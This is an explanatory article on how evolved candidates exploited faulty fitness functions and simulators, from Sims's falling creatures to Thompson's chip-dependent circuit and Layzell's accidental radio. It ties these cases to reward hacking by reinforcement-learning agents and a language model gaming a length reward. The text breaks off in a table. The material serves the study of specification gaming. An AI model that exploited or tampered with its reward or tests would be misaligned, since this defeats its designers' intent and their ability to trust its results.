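# Exploited fitness functions in evolutionary computation before deep reinforcement learning, and what later AI research kept

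## How evolutionary search works and how its score can be exploited

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that borrows its search method from natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by altering and recombining those that scored well. The methods date from the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg in Berlin worked on what became evolution strategies and John Holland described genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan, where students and colleagues later joined him. By the 1990s researchers were using these methods to design circuits, robot controllers and computer programs, among other things.

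Many of these researchers saw the score rise, sometimes to its maximum, while the winning candidate failed to do the task. Fitness exploitation means reaching a high fitness score without doing what the experimenter intended. People who train AI systems by reinforcement learning have had the same problem, which they have called reward hacking since about 2016.

### One generation by hand

The user of an evolutionary algorithm supplies a way to write candidate solutions as data and a fitness function, an automatic score that determines which candidates reproduce. In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) describes the simplest version, in which every candidate is a string of bits. The program starts with a random population and calculates the fitness of each string. It then draws pairs of parents, favouring fitter strings, and can draw the same string more than once. With a fixed probability,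 it cuts both parents at a random point and swaps their tails (recombination, or crossover). It then flips each bit of the offspring with a small probability (mutation). Once there are enough offspring, they replace the old population and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

Suppose the fitness function counts the ones in an eight-bit string, and the chance of selection is proportional to fitness. A population of four might look like this:

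| Candidate | String | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11010010 | 4 | 33% |
| B | 00100001 | 2 | 17% |
| C | 01110110 | 5 | 42% |
| D | 00001000 | 1 | 8% |

Suppose the program pairs A with C, and C with B, leaving D with no offspring. Cutting A and C after the third bit and swapping the tails gives 11010110 and 01110010. Doing the same with C and B after the fourth bit gives 01110001 and 00100110. A mutation then flips the third bit of the first offspring, making it 11110110. The new population scores 6, 4, 4 and 3, so the average has risen from 3 to 4.25 and the best score from 5 to 6.

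Selection uses only the score, not the reason anyone wanted ones, so an exploit spreads exactly as a real improvement with the same score would. Suppose that in a population of 100, 99 candidates score 1 and one scores 10 because of a fault in the scoring. Under proportional selection, the ratio of exploiting candidates to the rest grows about tenfold each generation. Without mutation or crossover, the exploit's share of the population rises from 1% to roughly 9%, then 50%, then 91%. It may therefore make up most of the population by the time the experimenter inspects a candidate.

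### What researchers evolved

Most of the cases come from a few fields. In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. The user writes tests for what the program should do, and the search generates the program. Researchers in evolvable hardware tried to evolve working electronic circuits, often by loading each design onto a reprogrammable chip and measuring its output. Researchers in evolutionary robotics tried to evolve robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, and did most of the scoring in simulation because real trials are slow and break equipment.

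Artificial life researchers, by contrast, build digital worlds mainly to study evolution itself. In these worlds, self-copying programs compete for memory or processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that such worlds often have no explicit fitness function or target outcome. Programs therefore have little to exploit until an experimenter adds a measurement or test for some purpose.

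### Four ways in

The intended goal of an evolutionary experiment is what the experimenter wants, such as a robot that walks well. The fitness function is a formula that stands in for that goal, such as the distance the robot covers before it falls. The evaluator is everything that produces the score, including the formula, the simulator, the robot's starting posture, the length of the trial, the ground and the code that defines a fall. An experimenter can get any of these three wrong. Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994 were supposed to walk, but they got high scores for speed by growing tall and toppling over.

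An exploit can enter at four places. Imagine that someone is evolving the controller of a toy boat, which is supposed to cross a pond:

- The formula measures the wrong thing. The score is distance travelled, and the boat goes round in circles near the bank until time runs out.
- The simulator is faulty. A rounding error in the simulated water gives the boat a small push whenever the rudder flips, and it crosses with the motor off.
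- The test conditions are too few or too regular. The wind blows from the west in every trial, and the boat holds one fixed rudder angle that fails in any other wind.
- The candidate can alter its own scoring. The controller shares memory with the scoring code and overwrites its crossing time with a zero.

Lehman and colleagues use broader categories, classing simulator and hardware faults as "unintended debugging" and nearly everything else as misspecified fitness functions. The finer division is more useful for choosing a repair, because a better formula won't fix the rounding error, and a perfect simulator won't help if the wind always blows from the west. The categories can still overlap. If the fitness function is the output of a physical model, an error in the model is also an error in the formula.

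Fitness functions often fail because they omit requirements so obvious to specialists that nobody thought to write them down. Lehman and colleagues report an evolved lens system that beat two supposedly optimal families of designs by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, Marc Schoenauer was trying to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks and rejected them outright.

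In both cases a person had to inspect the result, because whether a high score is an exploit depends on what the experimenter wanted, and the evaluator doesn't include that. A strange design that does the intended job is a success, and evolutionary algorithms have produced many of these, so surprise alone doesn't show that a design is an exploit.

### Exploitation is not deception

Evolutionary researchers also worried about a failure they called deception, which is easily confused with exploitation. A deceptive fitness function leads the search away from the goal even though its highest score does mark the goal. For example, a fitness function might award 4 points to the four-bit string 1111, which is the goal, and award every other string 3 points minus its number of ones. The string 0011 then earns 1 point. Turning on another bit lowers the score to 0 and turning one off raises it to 2,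 so selection pushes a population that starts there towards 0000, where it stays with 3 points.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this kind of trap with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had to reach a particular point, and its fitness was a constant minus its final distance from that point. The harder of the two maps had dead ends leading towards the goal, and a robot had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to get there. Search guided by fitness solved this map in 3 out of 40 runs, while search with randomly assigned fitness values solved it in 4.

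Their own definition of deception is looser than the one above. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. They note that this also differs from David Goldberg's original 1987 definition, which concerned recombination failing to assemble short pieces of good strings into the best string. Deception does not explain every failed run, however. In *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) found several independent causes of difficulty and warned against theories that concentrate on one.

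Getting stuck in a dead end is a different failure from exploiting the score. Anyone reading the log can see from a stuck robot's mediocre score that the search has stalled, whereas an exploit looks like success. A more thorough search, with a larger or more varied population, may get past a dead end, but if the evaluator has a flaw, that search will probably also find the flaw sooner.

### Fitness and reward

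In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step and receives a numerical reward (often zero) after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011) treat evolution as one way to solve this problem in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey written in the late 1990s and posted online in 2011. When they wrote it, the main alternative was temporal difference learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation or action.

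They compare the two on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner, can only move right or down, and collects the number written in each square. The best possible total is 17. An evolutionary algorithm gives each complete policy one score. The five policies in their sample population score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16, but these totals don't show which moves were mistakes. Q-learning, the best-known temporal difference method, instead keeps a value for each move in each square. In one square, moving right is worth 15 and moving down is worth 8, because the square below subtracts five points. The evolutionary algorithm also removes that bad move, but only indirectly, since policies containing it tend to have fewer offspring.

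Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning work differently, but both can be used to maximize the same total reward. When they are, an exploit that earns the highest possible total is the correct solution for both.

The other usual contrast is between blind variation and gradients, that is, calculated directions of improvement. For classical genetic algorithms this is fair, since mutation flips bits without regard to whether the flip will help. It is less fair to evolution strategies in their modern form. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks by adding random noise to the network's parameters, running a whole episode with each altered copy, and moving the parameters towards the noise that had scored well:

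$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\epsilon_i$ for the noise in copy $i$, $F_i$ for that copy's total score, $n$ for the number of copies, $\sigma$ for the noise size and $\alpha$ for the step size. The sum estimates the gradient of the average score across noisy copies of the current network. Policy gradient methods, a large family in reinforcement learning, also estimate a gradient, but they add noise to the actions instead of the parameters.

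Both methods try something, receive a score and shift towards whatever raised it. Neither uses information about how the evaluator computes that score, so either can exploit a bug in the scoring code.

Rewards at every step give the designer more chances to make mistakes. Designers often add small rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, and an agent may learn to pursue any of these rewards for its own sake. *EvoRL* (2025), which describes a software framework for combining evolution with reinforcement learning, lists as an advantage of evolution that it can handle rare or delayed rewards without good shaping. An evolutionary experiment can therefore use a simpler score in principle, but designers have given partial credit there too, because selection can't favor any individual when they all score zero.

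Some recent evidence suggests that the search method also affects how often exploits turn up. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer briefly. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length came to that of a short correct answer, so nonsense of the right length would earn the full reward. Models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, sometimes produced short runs of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies reached a comparable reward without doing so, over four runs at each of the two settings reported. The researchers suggest that this is because evolution strategies raise the average score of many slightly different models, and the models close to an isolated exploit seldom score well.

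This may be right, but one task and one base model are weak evidence, and the misbehaviour also stopped with GRPO once the researchers increased the penalty for drifting from the original model. The proposed mechanism also wouldn't prevent an exploit when similar solutions score well too. For example, if a tall body gets its speed by toppling over, so does a slightly taller one.

### Where the period ends

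The period ends with deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks to choose actions or estimate their value. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind reported a network that learned Atari games from the screen image, and they published the full account in *Nature* in 2015. Work on evolution continued, as the experiments of Salimans and colleagues show, but a second research community now had powerful optimisers of its own and began to find that they also exploited their scores.

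The name "reward hacking" came slightly later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made it one of five research problems for the new field, describing it as an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) replaces the reward with a fitness function, and the definition still holds. It also distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, in which the system achieves the goal but does damage on the way, such as breaking a vase.

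Amodei and colleagues called the existing work on reward hacking predominantly theoretical and asked for experiments that would induce it. They gave evolutionary examples one sentence, which mentioned a circuit that was meant to keep time but instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. By then, evolutionary researchers had been inducing reward hacking, mostly by accident, for more than twenty years.

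Their list of causes overlaps considerably with the four entry points. It includes measures that stop tracking the goal under strong optimisation (the formula), bugs that become more common as systems grow more complicated (which would cover a faulty simulator), and agents that tamper with the machinery computing their reward. It omits test conditions that are too few or too regular. The closest match is a problem they treat separately, robustness to distributional shift, which concerns systems that meet situations unlike those in training. The boat that only works in a west wind would probably belong there, although the person who evolved it would have seen it as another candidate that scored without learning to sail.

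## Simulated creatures and machines that exploited faulty physics

Before Karl Sims, researchers had evolved controllers for simulated figures but designed the bodies by hand, usually as two-dimensional stick figures. Sims, who worked at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, evolved three-dimensional bodies and their controllers together. The search could therefore change a creature's shape as well as its movements, which gave it many more ways to reach a high score.

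Each creature consisted of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its genome specified the size of each block, the type of each joint and a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. A population usually had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and the fittest survivors had the most offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor machine.

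### Bodies that fell over

For land creatures, fitness was average speed across the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early runs instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this paid. Suppose that a rigid tower of height $h$ tips over about the edge of its base. Its centre of mass starts $h/2$ above the ground and ends up about $h/2$ to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is

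$$\frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20}$$

Without taking a step, a 2-metre tower scores 0.1 metres per second by falling over, and a 10-metre tower scores 0.5. A mutation can make a creature taller by changing one number in the genome, and every small increase in height raises the score immediately. But walking needs several joints to push in the right order, and a creature with half of that ability may not move at all.

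To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims ran each simulation without friction or joint forces until the centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, and only then began to measure speed. By then, a leaning tower would be on the ground with no height left to turn into speed, so it would score zero unless it could move itself. In water, he similarly gave more weight to speed near the end of the trial so that a single push at the start wouldn't earn much.

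Settling removes the energy that a body has only because of its starting position. It might not topple a tower that stands on a flat base, which is already stable and could use a joint to push itself over once scoring began. In another experiment from 1994, Sims had two creatures compete for a cube between them. He settled the bodies first and made taller creatures start further back, but some still reached the cube by stretching out as they fell forward. Whether this was an exploit is debatable, since the aim was to reach the cube.

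Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, later had similar trouble twice in a row. Using a different simulator, he bred creatures to jump as high as possible, and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, the jumper scores about 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm, while a motionless tower 30 cm tall scores 15 cm.

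Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower earned nothing for its height. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krčah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a heavy "head" of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot could rise about as far as the pole was long, so the score again rewarded tall creatures.

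Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part. If the simulator redetermines which part is lowest at each moment, neither of Krčah's exploits would score well under that formula. A tower always has a part on the ground, and so does a somersaulting pole for nearly all of its fall. Krčah's second formula instead tracked the block that was lowest at the start. The two formulas sound almost the same, and the difference matters only for a body that turns upside down.

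### Energy from nowhere

A good fitness function doesn't help if the simulator gets the physics wrong. Sims at first simulated his creatures' motion with Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step and updates positions and speeds accordingly. This assumption causes little error when the creatures move slowly, but more when they move fast, because the forces then change a lot within a step.

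A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the error can get. Its energy $E$ should never change, but under Euler's method each step of length $\Delta t$ multiplies it:

$$E_{\text{next}} = \left(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2\right) E$$

Here $\omega$ measures how fast the weight swings. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a ten-second trial has 1,000 steps. If $\omega = 1$, or one swing about every six seconds, the weight gains roughly 10% in energy over the trial. If it swings ten times as fast, its energy grows about 21,000-fold.

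Sims's swimmers were more complicated than a spring, but they benefited from the same kind of error. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which created false energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator he eventually described in print used a more accurate method, which estimates its error and adjusts its time step.

Jumping exposed a different bug, in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. Any reasonable measure of jumping, including the one that resists Krčah's exploits, would have given this a high score, because the creature did leave the simulated ground.

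Sims (1994) warned that bugs in a simulation, even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures." He added that relying on the creatures to find bugs could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical. His web page for the short film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) points to a reel of "bloopers" that shows some of the cheating.

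Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots, each made of small cells, in a simulator whose accuracy depended on the robot. To save computing time, the simulator gave robots with few cells long time steps, using the rule of thumb that robots with more cells were likely to be less stable and so needed shorter steps.

Selection reduced the bodies to only a few cells, which lengthened the simulator's time steps. The bottom cells could then sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back out. In many simulators this upward force is proportional to the depth, so the energy grows with the square of the depth. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

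According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The last two changes addressed the underlying problem, which was that a robot's body determined how accurately the simulator modeled it. This is close to a candidate altering its own scoring, although no robot could change the simulator's code.

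### A brake that needed no force

Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology, ran into a faulty simulator while working on reliable software. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program and take a majority vote, but this only helps if the versions fail on different inputs. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) proposed evolving the versions instead of paying several teams to write them.

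The test problem was to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable and two braked drums of tape. After every 10 metres of cable, the program received the length released and the speed of the drum, and set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. The aircraft weighed 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop them within 335 metres, keep the deceleration below 2.8 g, and respect limits on the force in the cable and on the aircraft's hook.

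The fitness function summed the penalties on these four criteria, so a perfect program scored zero. Three of the four penalized excessive force. A brake that applies no force satisfies those three and normally fails only because the aircraft runs off the end.

Feldt expected a long search, but programs with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002), he explains that at a crucial point in the simulation the programs returned "not-a-number", a special value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The simulator then recorded a successful stop that had used no energy. Comparisons such as "greater than" are always false for this value, so code that adds a penalty if the force is greater than 360 kilonewtons would add nothing.

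Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, instead report that the programs created forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The 2002 account is probably closer to what happened, because Feldt's programs used floating-point numbers in Java, which become infinity rather than zero when they grow too large. However, subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number, so an overflow may still have started the problem.

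Feldt found the exploit easily once he looked for it, because it had spread through the whole population and following one simulated landing step by step revealed the fault. He corrected the fault, checked the rest of the simulator for similar ones and restarted the experiment.

The published results suggest that the repair worked. Feldt evolved 80 programs, scoring each on 25 simulated landings during evolution, and then tested each on 10,000. The best program failed 392 of these tests and the worst failed 3,609, whereas a program using the old exploit would presumably have passed them all. Many of the failures also made physical sense. For example, programs often braked light, fast aircraft too hard, apparently because they made poor use of the aircraft's mass.

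But the 10,000 landings took place in the same simulator, so they could reveal overfitting to the 25 training cases, but not errors in the simulator. If the simulator had made every aircraft slightly too easy to stop, all 10,000 tests would have contained the same mistake. Feldt had seen the danger in general terms, and the 1998 paper calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure".

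In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999), he also suggested using this kind of search early in a project, evolving many programs to find out which inputs and requirements were difficult. For instance, none of his 400 evolved controllers had exceeded the limit on the cable force, which he took as a hint that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. That inference depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which ignored oscillation caused by stretch in the tape.

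By 2002 Feldt was deliberately using evolution to find software faults, having first done so by accident. His workbench evolved tests for a piece of software and rewarded those that showed behaviour it hadn't seen before. A developer then judged whether each test was valid and whether the software had responded correctly, because the search couldn't distinguish faults from unexpected but correct behaviour. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) summarises a small case study in which the tests exposed faults in both a program and its specification. The idea wasn't wholly new, since other researchers had already used evolutionary algorithms to generate test data.

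### Watch, patch and rerun

Nearly everyone in these cases noticed a suspicious score or watched the winner, worked out the trick, blocked it and ran the search again. Peter Bentley, an evolutionary computation researcher whom Feldt quotes, described developers adding another constraint to prevent each unwanted result.

The method often worked. After Sims's repairs, his runs produced paddlers, water snakes, inchworms and creatures that hopped or crawled. In NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers dealt with the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

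William Punch was helping a group of physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested energy model as the fitness function, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model to forbid this, the next run also found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues tell this as a funny story, and it also illustrates that fixing one flaw in a fitness function can leave others for the search to exploit.

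A clean run after a patch is weak evidence that no exploits remain. If a remaining flaw turns up in one run out of ten, twenty clean runs in a row will still happen about 12% of the time. A larger population or a longer run may also expose a flaw that did not appear in earlier runs.

Watching the simulations could miss exploits too. Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run, since watching every trial would have taken too much patience. The exploits that researchers caught by watching were probably the more obvious ones, such as a tower that falls over instead of walking. Nobody would notice by eye that a plausible walker gets 3% of its speed from a rounding error.

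Fixes to a simulator's code also apply only to that simulator. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with an off-the-shelf physics engine. Anyone who does this can copy the settling period from Sims's description, but has to fix any bugs in the new engine separately.

A more general check would compare the energy that a creature's joints put in with the energy that appears in its motion. In principle, this could catch the twitching swimmers, the colliding corners and the vibrating robots even if nobody had foreseen them. It would also have flagged Feldt's aircraft, which lost energy without any braking. It wouldn't catch the falling towers or Krčah's somersaults, because their energy was real and the score was at fault. Even a good simulator gains or loses a little energy, so the check needs a tolerance,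 and selection would then favour creatures that stay just within it. Researchers who wanted to build their robots could also add noise and vary the conditions so that a delicate trick no longer earned a high score.

### Deep reinforcement learning agents in simulators

Sims's tower reappeared in 2018 in work by David Ha, who let a learning algorithm adjust the body of a simulated two-legged walker along with the policy that controlled it. He normally limited how far the algorithm could change each body part. When he removed the limits, it produced a very tall walker that fell over and landed near the exit. Limiting height caps the reward a body can get by falling, while Sims's settling period removes the reward for an unstable starting position at any height.

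OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, published in 2019, exploited their simulator. Two teams played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Some seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the floor to get over the hiders' walls. They could do this because agents could propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground. Hiders sometimes got rid of the ramps by forcing them out through the arena's walls.

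With further training, the hiders began to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them, which ended the advantage of box riding without a patch from the researchers. Sims's twitching swimmers had no opponent, so he had to find and fix the bug himself. An opponent only partly replaces this work, because it isn't trained to counter an exploit that doesn't lower its reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the evolutionary collection, gathers 26 such stories from across machine learning. It separates agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. This is roughly the difference between Sims's towers and his twitching swimmers. The paper describes models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to both. Its stories are hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens,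 but they do show that faulty simulators are still unsafe to optimise against when deep reinforcement learning replaces evolution.

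## Circuits and robots that worked only where they were tested

Karl Sims's twitching swimmers and Robert Feldt's aircraft controllers scored well by exploiting physics that existed only in a simulator. A researcher can rule out that kind of exploit by running every candidate on real equipment, as Adrian Thompson did with electronic circuits at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. But every chip has small quirks, and Thompson found that a circuit evolved on one chip can come to depend on them.

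### A circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in on-chip memory. A computer can rewrite those bits to turn the chip into a different circuit almost at once. Thompson (1996) presents the circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* as the first evolved directly on such a chip.

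The chip was a pre-release Xilinx XC6216 with 64 by 64 cells, and the experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell could pass signals to its four neighbours and compute a simple function of two or three inputs. Configuring a cell took 18 bits, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. No string could damage the chip, so the program could load any of them without checking.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat, at least 200,000 times as long.

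To score a candidate, the equipment fed it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the integrator's reading for burst $t$, the fitness is

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the tones, whichever tone gives the higher voltage.

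The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%, but the experiment depended on that difference. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output spends half its time at 5 volts for either tone, so it should score zero. However, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with equal constants the copying circuits received a small score and the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the discrepancy and chose constants that cancelled it. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, but this failed because small improvements didn't raise the score.

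The population had 50 circuits. The best one survived each generation unchanged, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each of the others. Each evaluation took five seconds, so the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,800, it produced the right output apart from rapid glitches on one tone, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

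Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. One such cell's output was connected to nothing, but fixing it severely degraded the circuit. Two signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

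How the circuit measures time is still not fully clear. Later probing found no activity inside it while the input was high, yet its output reflected how long a pulse had lasted within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell mention parasitic capacitance as a possible explanation. Parasitic capacitance is the slight tendency of wires and transistors to store charge, which designers normally treat as a nuisance.

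### How much it depended on its surroundings

During evolution the chip's case stayed between about 26 and 36 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The input frequency at which the output switched changed with the temperature. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time.

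The evidence that the circuit worked only in one location is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Layzell (1998) states in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the circuit failed on another chip or on another area of the same chip. Thompson found a milder effect in the 1996 experiment when he moved the final population to a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population again contained a perfect circuit. Both accounts may be fair, since a 7% loss could make a circuit useless if it took the form of stray pulses.

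Researchers at Bell Labs had similar trouble with circuits evolved to toggle an output at a chosen frequency. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies changed with temperature and with the particular piece of silicon.

### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a circuit board to make such results easier to analyse. It had about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in any combination, and he could attach measuring equipment to any connection. In one experiment, he plugged in ten transistors and tried to evolve a steady 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors.

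At first Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This didn't work, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and so the search had nothing to select. He therefore gave credit for a strong output even if it was only noise. The fitness function had three parts:

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz}\end{cases}$$

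Here $a$ is the amplitude of the output and $f$ its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency, $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$, rewards a steady signal. The final bracket is largest when the frequency is on target, and $k$ is a constant. The 60 Hz limit kept circuits from earning credit for picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

In 10 of the 20 runs, the search produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell explain that these circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The 20 samples covered only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

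The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open switch, which let almost no current through and so made the input very sensitive. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object.

Layzell also guarded against aliasing, in which a computer that samples a signal too slowly can mistake a fast oscillation for a slow one. At 1,000 samples per second, for instance, a 1,100 Hz signal gives the same readings as a 100 Hz signal. Layzell's equipment avoided this error by converting the frequency to a voltage before the computer took its samples. The Bell Labs circuits did exploit aliasing, using a harmonic (a multiple) of the target frequency to satisfy the fitness function, according to *Evolving oscillators in silico*.

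Other circuits on Layzell's board depended on objects nobody had considered part of the experiment. Some needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because its input gave current a path to ground, and they stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading them from the computer made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

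### Whether these were exploits

Neither team regarded its results as cheating. Engineers restrict how the parts of a circuit interact because they couldn't otherwise predict what the whole circuit will do. Thompson argued that evolution doesn't need these restrictions, since it selects circuits only by their measured behaviour, and he wanted to find out what it could produce without them. By that standard, a circuit with 32 cells and some unexplained coupling between them was a success.

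The tone discriminator also did the task its fitness function described, which was to distinguish two tones on that chip, in that room. It failed only if the goal was a design that works on every XC6216, and in that case the fault was testing it on just one. Thompson made the same point about temperature, writing that the circuit worked over the whole range it had been exposed to and "no more could reasonably be expected of it."

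The radio is closer to an exploit. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and a circuit that amplifies signals from a nearby computer isn't one. Its output would presumably stop when the computer was switched off. The search couldn't get started without some reward for noisy output, but that reward also helped these circuits score highly.

Bird and Layzell nevertheless thought that the radio was the more interesting result. They considered it only the second device to construct a new kind of sensor for itself. The first was an electrochemical device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew between electrodes in a dish of solution. Pask trained it in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one by rewarding it with more current. Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation practically can't produce a new sensor, because its programmer must decide beforehand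 which parts of the environment can affect the device.

That argument is about the origin of sensors, and it can be right even though the radio failed as an oscillator. A circuit that is open to its environment can evolve a new sensor, but it can also come to depend on something incidental, such as a nearby soldering iron. AI safety writers later used the radio mainly as an example of such dependence.

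### Scoring each circuit on several chips

Engineers have long dealt with components that vary. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. Someone who knows the gain of one particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The usual design uses about four times as many external components and works as long as the gain exceeds some minimum. If an evolutionary search tests circuits on only one chip, adding components to tolerate variation between chips does not improve a circuit's fitness.

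Thompson proposed changing the test to favor circuits that worked under varied conditions. He planned to take about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage and score each circuit on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. Layzell considered two alternatives. Restricting the search to components unaffected by temperature would rule out too many useful circuits, and it wasn't clear how to do this. Changing the temperature of a single chip during every evaluation would take far too long and could damage the packaging. He thought using several chips was the only practical method, but worried that it would prevent evolution from using physical effects that nobody had yet discovered.

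To see why the method should work, suppose that one circuit scores 1.0 on a particular chip by using a quirk of that chip, and 0 on all others, while a circuit that doesn't rely on such quirks scores 0.7 on every chip.

| Test | Exploit | Honest circuit | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one chip with the quirk | 1.0 | 0.7 | Exploit |
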